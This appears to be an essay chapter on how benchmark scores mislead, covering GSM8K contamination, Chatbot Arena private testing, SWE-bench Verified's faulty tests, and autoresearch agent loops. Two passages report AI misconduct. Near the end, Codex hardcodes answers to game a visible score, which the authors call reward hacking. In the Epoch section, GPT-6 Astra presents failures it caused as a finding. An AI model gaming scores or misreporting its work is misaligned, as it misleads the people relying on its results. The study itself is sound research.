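On ImageNet, nearly all competitors trained on the same images, which did not include the test images. Large language models learn from text gathered across the open web, and that text may include the test questions. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points out that people who test such a model neither know nor control what it was trained on. A handful of companies now build most of the strongest models, and they keep the training data, and often the models themselves, private.

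This affected two prominent language model benchmarks in different ways. GSM8K is a fixed set of arithmetic problems, which can leak into training data. Chatbot Arena collects new questions from the public every day, so it has no fixed test to leak. However, companies could test many versions of a model there and publish only one version's score.

### How test questions reach a model

Some test questions were on the web before they were made into a benchmark. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the examples of MATH, a set of problems from US mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from practice tests for exams such as the US medical licensing exam.

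Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, cites evidence that this filter misses paraphrased questions, and that models can also pick up test material from other datasets derived from the benchmark. Some developers now check for more than exact copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from GSM8K and other benchmarks, looking for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. A check this thorough is much harder to run on training data drawn from a large part of the web.

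A test question that appears in the training data may not have raised the score. A more direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall, as Recht and colleagues did with photographs.

### New problems for GSM8K

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. It has about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages that makes in a year. By June 2024 the best models were getting over 95% of the test problems right.

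*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote others that needed a similar number of steps. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

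The new problems seem to be no harder than the old ones. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models of that generation could solve very few such problems.

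The largest drops on the new problems were 8 percentage points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude lost little or nothing. For a model that gets 80% right, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 1.6 points between two tests of this size, so a drop in nearly every model of a family is better evidence than a small drop in one model, which could be chance.

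Models with inflated scores could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small drops among the strongest models. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

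Memorizing answers helps a model only on problems it would otherwise get wrong. A model that can solve 95% of new problems would gain at most 5 points from memorizing the whole test, while one that can solve 60% could gain 40. So a small drop in a strong model's score on new problems is weak evidence that the test was missing from its training data.

### Signs of memorized questions

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to produce a test question word for word. For a question with c characters, made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, Zhang and colleagues calculated

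(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁).

Models tend to assign higher probability to text they saw in training. Those that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test set also tended to have larger drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

This relationship is fairly weak, and the exceptions suggest that leaked questions were not the only cause. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest value of all the models and its instruction-following version had the highest, yet their scores were inflated by similar amounts. Math-Shepherd, a model specialized for mathematics, had a relatively low value but one of the largest drops. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and the grades may have conveyed how to solve GSM8K problems without conveying the problems themselves. Llemma's developers found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, but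 it did about as well on the new problems as on the old.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have used GSM8K scores to choose among versions of a model, or collected training data that resembled the benchmark. Choosing by score is adaptive overfitting, which did little damage on Kaggle and ImageNet. Collecting similar data mattered little on ImageNet, where competitors shared a training set, but it has a large effect on comparisons between language models.

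### Practice on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. A developer might add question-and-answer text to the training data, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark scores. The data need not include the test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider the practice cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

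They tested 56 models and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later, when developers had begun to describe such practices in their reports. Because a model trained with more computation usually scores higher, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c₀ is the point below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

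The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models improved the most, and some rose from chance-level scores to well above chance.

Memorized questions are an unlikely explanation for newer models' lead on MMLU. ARC and HellaSwag normally present a question without listing the options, and the option to which a model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. In that format, newer models had no clear lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the same questions but listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the list of options from MMLU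 eliminated their lead there, so the newer models were better at multiple choice but didn't necessarily know more.

Giving the models the same practice also changed how model families compared. Before this practice, Qwen 1.5, whose developers had included instruction-following examples in pretraining, scored higher than Llama 2 at every level of computation. Pythia, whose training text probably contained few such examples, did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three families improved with computation at about the same rate.

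These results are consistent with real progress after 2023, because they compare models at equal computation and developers were using more of it. Newer models also needed fewer parameters to reach the same performance, which makes them cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B. People who use a model without training it further benefit from the practice it has already had. Scores after equal practice are more useful for choosing a model to train further.

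Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects on five newer benchmarks and in 36 models already tuned to follow instructions or chat. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extended the idea to reasoning models and harder mathematics, including AIME, a US contest for high-school students. AIME has no official training set. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on MATH500, a sample of MATH problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the training data.

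The researchers therefore let each model practice on the benchmark itself, with almost no answers provided. A model first practiced on a single problem with a known answer and received a reward for solving it. It then answered the test questions many times and received a reward for each answer that matched its most common one. To check that models weren't just adapting to particular questions, the researchers had them practice on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The models did almost equally well there.

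In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning beat the original by 27 points on average. The difference almost disappeared after every version was trained on the same practice material. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's output and kept its lead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But some developers had made the fine-tuned versions with similar reward-based training, so the original model may have learned the same useful skill from its practice. The experiment does show that this skill was easy to learn, which matters when comparing training methods.

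Practice also made the rankings on different tests more alike. Models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of math problems, before practice and much more similarly afterward. So the rankings of language models had been less stable than ImageNet's, and preparing the models equally restored some of that stability.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from paired contests. Leaving ties aside, a model with score a beats one with score b with probability

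1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A model that is 100 points ahead should therefore win 64% of the votes, and one that is 10 points ahead just over 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site. The team found that companies could enter unreleased models under aliases, see how they did, and withdraw them without the scores becoming public. In March 2025, the month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the site and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

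That entry was not the model that Meta offered for download. In an April 2025 statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and to update the rules.

### How much does private testing help?

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests several variants with an average score of 1200 and keeps the best. They report in a summary that ten variants raise the highest score by about 100 points, but this conflicts with the main text, where 20 variants raise it by about 50.

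Arena replied that these numbers depend entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation of identical models, the best of 50 gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing luck with real differences between variants. By the earlier best-of-many calculation, picking the top score among 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each gains about 14 points by luck, so Arena's figure is plausible. For ten variants to yield 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65, roughly ten times what chance would produce with that many votes, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters liked them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, makes this distinction and argues that finding the better variant is part of what a benchmark is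 for.

Singh and colleagues also tried this with real models. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points or more, and the margins overlap in both pairs. With such margins, two identical models would typically score about 12 points apart. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that private testing brings large gains, but it does show that luck can move a model several places when many scores are close. A company that can withdraw the lower score benefits from that luck.

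If voters really prefer the selected variant, more votes won't remove its advantage. The model may be better, or it may just suit Arena's voters. The comparison is also unfair to companies that entered only one version, much as Fregonara and colleagues' experiments suggest for models tuned on a test set. Arena says that all developers may test as many variants as its capacity allows, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Willison objected that Arena's response skipped the most interesting point, which is that the withdrawn models' scores remain unpublished.

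Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. In another example of training on the test task, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from none to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that a language model, not a person, judges ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena results, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show that extra training on Arena data would raise both scores equally.

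On September 18, 2025, Arena began putting a "preliminary" tag on models that had been on the site anonymously before their release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The tag stays until a model collects enough new votes, which reduce the effect of earlier luck, as a separate test set would. The tag doesn't show how many variants a company tried or how they scored. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

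### Which of ImageNet's protections were lost

ImageNet models lost more points on their new test than any model lost on GSM1k, but their losses were similar, so their ranking hardly changed. On GSM1k, some models lost 8 points and others lost none, so two models with the same GSM8K score could perform substantially differently on new problems. Language models lacked the shared training data that had kept preparation roughly equal among ImageNet models.

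Web data also weakens Arora and Zhang's argument that a model with a short description can't contain much information about the test. Web pages written after the test came out can contain the test and people's solutions to it, and a short description of a network trained on those pages leaves that information out.

Arena kept some protection against leaked questions because visitors keep writing new ones, but it lost equal access. ImageNet researchers could also try many versions in private and publish the best, but anyone with the public validation images could do this, and there were enough images to make luck unimportant. For 27 equally good models with 80% accuracy, the best score on 50,000 images would be less than 0.4 percentage points too high on average. On Arena, with 3,000 votes per model, it would be about 13 rating points too high, and Bansal and Maini note that people publicly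 discuss leads of 5 to 20.

Outsiders also became less able to check results. Recht and colleagues could run published ImageNet models on new images themselves, but Zhang and colleagues had to send their new problems, GSM1k, to companies' servers to test private language models. The companies could in principle have kept the problems for training. Zhang and colleagues initially kept GSM1k unpublished and set aside a few additional problems in case it leaked.

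When a test is kept secret, others must trust the organization that runs it. Bansal and Maini point out that Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, evaluates models from OpenAI and Cohere and lists both as customers. They illustrated a subtler bias with two language models standing in for the staff of two testing companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. The copy trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers won 61% of comparisons when Claude was the judge but 49% when GPT-4o was. A test like GSM1k is less open to this bias because each problem has one numerical answer, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

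## SWE-bench: passing tests and doing useful programming work

Unlike a GSM8K problem, a programming task usually has many acceptable solutions, and a good one must also suit the people who will maintain the code. SWE-bench, for years a standard benchmark for AI programming agents, nevertheless scores solutions automatically by running tests. Researchers have since asked project maintainers to judge fixes that passed the tests, and others have measured how AI affects programmers' output at work.

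### Bug reports from real projects

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to read and improve. Many use GitHub, a website where people report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers then merge it into the official version or ask for changes.

*SWE-bench* (2023) turned 2,294 resolved issues from 12 popular Python projects into benchmark tasks. A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must edit the code without seeing the tests used to check its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The others already pass on the old code and should still pass after the edit, to check that it hasn't broken something else. A solution counts only if every test passes.

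In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues, or 45 of them. Some of the others were close to impossible, because the description was vague or the tests checked for something the description didn't mention. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the issues, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 good ones. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced this subset on August 13, 2024, and it became the version on which most developers reported results.

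By early 2025, leading models resolved 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose to 74.9% around August 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026. The switch to a cleaner set of problems explains part of the rise since 2023, but most of it must be real improvement at passing these tests, because cleaner problems alone could not raise the score from 2% to 81%.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting Verified

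On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%).

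| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation, so other correct solutions fail | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description doesn't mention that name, so a model can fix the problem and still fail because it gave its function a different name. Another task comes from a pull request that resolved three issues, and its tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

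OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains why such faults are common. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, which they have often discussed at length with the maintainers. They aren't trying to write tests that every correct solution would pass.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone are 16.4% of Verified. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best models, at 80.9%, had almost no room left to improve legitimately.

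A model can pass a faulty test if it has already learned what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter of that name. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole rise over the previous six months. This doesn't prove that leaks caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

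To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the approach to draw out memorized details. All three reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another task and its fix from little more than the task's identification number.

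This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but weaker evidence about the effect on scores, because OpenAI did not measure how many points the leaks had added. Zhang and colleagues did measure this for GSM8K, by writing new problems. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks using the same method.

### What project maintainers would accept

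OpenAI's audit looked for correct solutions that fail the tests. Poor solutions can also pass, which matters more to anyone who reads the score as a measure of useful work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes for 95 issues, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

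The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each fix. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, although on average they rated these as 90% of the way to being ready. Much of the disagreement was apparently about finishing touches.

Maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. METR divided these acceptance rates by 68% to adjust for the maintainers' general strictness. Even after this adjustment, about half of the passing AI fixes would not have been good enough to merge.

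Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, despite passing every test. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models, although it passed about as many tests as the best of them.

The comparison between AI and people was unequal because people could revise their work after comments, while the models had a single attempt. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human fixes. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though real projects often require them. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults, and all five models are now more than a year old. Although the result is a good estimate of how much the tests missed in 2025, it is a poor guide to what models can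 do when they revise their work after a person's comments.

METR and OpenAI asked different questions, which may help explain why they seem to disagree about how often good solutions fail. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 AI fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed fix for only one issue. OpenAI found faulty tests in more than half of the tasks it audited. A fix can do what the issue asked, fail an unfair test, and still be too untidy for a maintainer to merge. METR's weaker models also failed many ordinary tasks, where the tests were probably right.

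### The level and the slope

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic test score, with a standard error of 2.7. This gap is well established. METR also found that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model at its release, the difference in growth shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

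Suppose the slower rise is real. It could mean that developers were increasingly training models to pass tests without writing better code, which is what critics of benchmarks would expect. But a constant discount would look much the same. If P is the share of issues on which a model passes the tests, and maintainers accept a fixed fraction s of the passing fixes, then the share of issues with an acceptable fix is

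U = s × P.

When the share of issues that pass the tests (P) rises by ten points, the share fixed acceptably (U) rises by only 10 × s, where s is the share of passing fixes that are acceptable. In METR's sample, P rose from 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet some 15 months later, or about 28 points a year. P averaged 56% across the five models, and the adjusted acceptance rate was about 57% of that. If s stayed at 0.57, U would rise by 16 points a year, 12 fewer than P. METR's estimate of this gap, 9.6 points a year, fits well. The data therefore show no sign that passing fixes became less acceptable as scores rose, although five models are too few to rule it out.

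The discount still matters for forecasting. If s stayed at 0.57, someone who extrapolated the test scores to 100% and expected models to resolve every issue unaided would be too optimistic.

A benchmark can also miss progress. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, a difference that could easily be chance. According to METR, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. As a benchmark approaches saturation, more of the remaining progress may be in qualities it doesn't measure.

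### More code at work

A model with a higher SWE-bench score does not necessarily make programmers faster. When models could already resolve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects with and without AI tools. They were 19% slower with the tools.

Later evidence from a company is much more favorable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

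AI may not account for all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so better models or something unrelated could have caused it. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect.

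Developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to raise the number of pull requests, which was the company's official target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. This suggests that sudden failures didn't become more common, but developers reverse a change only if they notice a fault and choose to undo the whole change. The share of reversals therefore doesn't measure how much code works today but will be hard to maintain.

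The share of pull requests reviewed by a person also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. METR's maintainers had found faults in half of the fixes that passed automatic tests, so less human review could let many such faults through. The company's developers used newer models and could correct the code before submitting it, which may have made up for some of the lost review. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

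Releases of better models had no clear separate effect. Three came out during the study, including Claude Opus 4.5, but AI users did not gain significantly more after any of them than colleagues who weren't using AI that month. The test is weak, because few developers were still working without AI, and a model that also improved automated review would have helped both groups. Output did grow as people used the tools more. AI use raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller estimate could not be distinguished from zero. SWE-bench's tasks come from long-established projects, where this study gives less reason to expect a large gain.

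The company had no limits on AI spending, and its bill for one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. He and his colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They also note that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

### From code to finished work

Other researchers evaluate the finished product rather than the code. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to web applications, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the index was released and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Part of this rapid gain came from better supporting software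 for the newer models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a chart, building an interactive data tool and planning an experiment. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Epoch's researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they apply to colleagues' work.

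The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

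In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that again none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ considerably at a particular job. Some of the 17-point gap may be luck, since there were so few tasks, and the gap may differ for programming, since Epoch's work is mostly research and design.

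The failure on every task is also less serious than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

Benchmark gains became useful at different speeds partly because a useful draft doesn't have to be as good as a finished product. A fix that needs corrections can still save a programmer time, so models could increase the amount of code produced long before maintainers would merge most of their fixes unchanged. By 2026 that increase was large, at least in a favorable setting. Individual fixes had also improved, but in METR's sample only about half as many were ready to merge as the test scores suggested. There is less evidence of added value, which He and colleagues did not measure, and agents still failed most of the freelance projects in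 the Remote Labor Index. An employer saves the whole cost of a task only when nobody has to check or repair the result, which is nearly the case for Epoch's basic charts.

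## Autoresearch and PostTrainBench: agents that optimize a single score

In every loop described so far, people decided what to try next. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI agent make those decisions. The agent changes a model's training code, checks a single score, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats the process without supervision. Researchers soon ran similar automated research loops on other tasks and tested the limits of the agents' abilities.

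### How autoresearch works

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has three main files. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains the design and training procedure of a small language model in about 630 lines of code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions written by the person who sets up the run.

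In each round, the agent edits the training file, trains a new model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and reads a single validation score. If the score improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

The score measures, in bits per byte, how well the model predicts text it did not train on, and lower is better. Like the earlier test for memorized GSM8K questions, it uses the probability that the model gives to each successive token. Because every edited version trains for the same five minutes, a larger model scores better only if it makes up for its slower training. But the best design depends on the machine, so people with different GPUs can't compare results.

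### What the agent found

Karpathy let an agent run for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article, reports that the agent had worked on a 12-layer model and that the gains carried over to a 24-layer model.

The 11% comes from a contest that Karpathy runs for *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), the larger project on which autoresearch is based. Contestants try to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The agent's changes cut the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is better evidence than a lower validation score, because a separate benchmark determines when a model has reached GPT-2's level.

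Most of the improvements corrected oversights or adjusted settings. For example, the agent found that a missing multiplier was spreading the model's attention over too many words. People had made larger gains shortly before. Between late January and early March 2026, they cut the contest time from 3.04 hours to 2.02, mostly by switching to a different training dataset. The published version of autoresearch forbids changing the data, so an agent that followed its rules could not have switched datasets.

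The agent keeps a change after any improvement, however small, so it can also keep a useless change that scored better by luck. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* gives an interim count of 29 kept changes after 276 experiments. If that was the same run, some of the kept changes did not make the final list of 20. Testing the changes on a larger model helps remove those that were kept by luck, and *nanochat* accepts only changes that work for models of every size.

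Gains found on a small model do not always transfer to a larger one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first tuned a small network on CIFAR-10 and then moved to a larger network on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. Mixup, a technique that blends training images, raised the error by 0.68 percentage points on the first task but lowered it by 0.77 points on the second. The agent kept its old settings without comment and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. Because the network and the dataset both changed, the reversal may have little to do with network size.

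Some critics told Karpathy that this was just AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker because, unlike a language model, they can't write arbitrary code, read research or learn from earlier experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) provides some support for this. An agent that could change only settings and design options reached 0.98 times the result of manual tuning, while one that could rewrite the code reached 1.10 times that result, after which more rounds brought no further improvement.

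### Beside the human loop

| Part of the loop | Public benchmark | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes | Many teams with their own ideas | One agent |
| What may change | Nearly anything about the method | One file of training code |
| Scoring | A test set, often with a public leaderboard | One validation score after five minutes of training |
| Keeping changes | Other researchers adopt a method or ignore it | The agent keeps any edit that improves the score |
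| Passing on results | Papers, shared code and trained models | A log and the latest version of the code |
| Choosing the goal | Researchers who build and adopt benchmarks | The person who sets up the run |

Karpathy had been doing the same thing by hand. He would change something in *nanochat*, retrain a 12-layer model for about five minutes and look at the result. Autoresearch automates this daily routine of one researcher, but not the exchange between researchers, which Karpathy wants to add next by having many agents work together.

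That exchange seems to matter. Prime Intellect, an AI company, logged about 10,000 runs in which agents competed in another contest to train a small language model efficiently. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining existing methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records set by people to keep improving.

Researchers also reuse what worked on earlier problems. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested whether agents benefit from keeping their code and notes as they move between related tasks. On average, the five agents tested found good solutions sooner when they kept this material. But only Claude Sonnet 4.6 both kept a substantial advantage under stricter comparisons and ended with clearly better results.

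### The same loop with and without withheld data

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran the loop on a problem from their app, which helps people memorize the Quran. A program receives a transcript of someone speaking, which may contain errors. It must identify the verses the person recited and split the transcript by verse, or report that the recording isn't a recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for identifying verses, splitting the transcript and rejecting other speech. A perfect program scores 0, and one that rejects every recording scores 2.

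They compared Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. In the first study, the agents improved their programs on the same 258 recordings that determined the score, and the error report listed the right answers. Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's averaged 0.007.

All six programs used the same general algorithm, and much of Codex's lead came from memorizing answers. Its programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's contained none. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when progress slowed. Codex was only modestly ahead at that point and gained most of its final lead afterward. Memorizing raised the score without achieving the task, since a memorized answer is useless for the next user's recording. In that sense it was reward hacking,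 though the instructions didn't forbid it.

For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues gave the agents 151 recordings to work with and withheld the other 107. They removed the correct answers from the error report, told both agents about the withheld recordings, and blocked each run from accessing the other runs' files. The memorized verse numbers disappeared. The table shows average errors over three runs.

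| Agent | Visible recordings | Withheld recordings | Withheld, ignoring the rejection of other speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Codex | 0.020 | 0.251 | 0.085 |

Codex's two withheld scores differ because one of its programs accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. Only two of the withheld recordings weren't recitations, so this single mistake added 0.5 to the program's error. On the rest of the task, Codex's programs were better on average and more consistent than Claude's, although Claude's best program was as good as Codex's best.

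The visible scores were still badly inflated. In two of Codex's runs, the error on withheld recordings was about ten times the visible error. Late tuning had improved the visible score without making the program better or worse on new recordings. Similarly, ImageNet models scored lower on new photographs, but the better models still did better.

The same agent memorized answers in one set-up and found a good general method in the other. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's solutions not to transfer. They changed four things at once, so the experiment can't show which change stopped the memorizing. The warning may have mattered least, since withholding the answers left little to memorize and new recordings made memorized answers useless.

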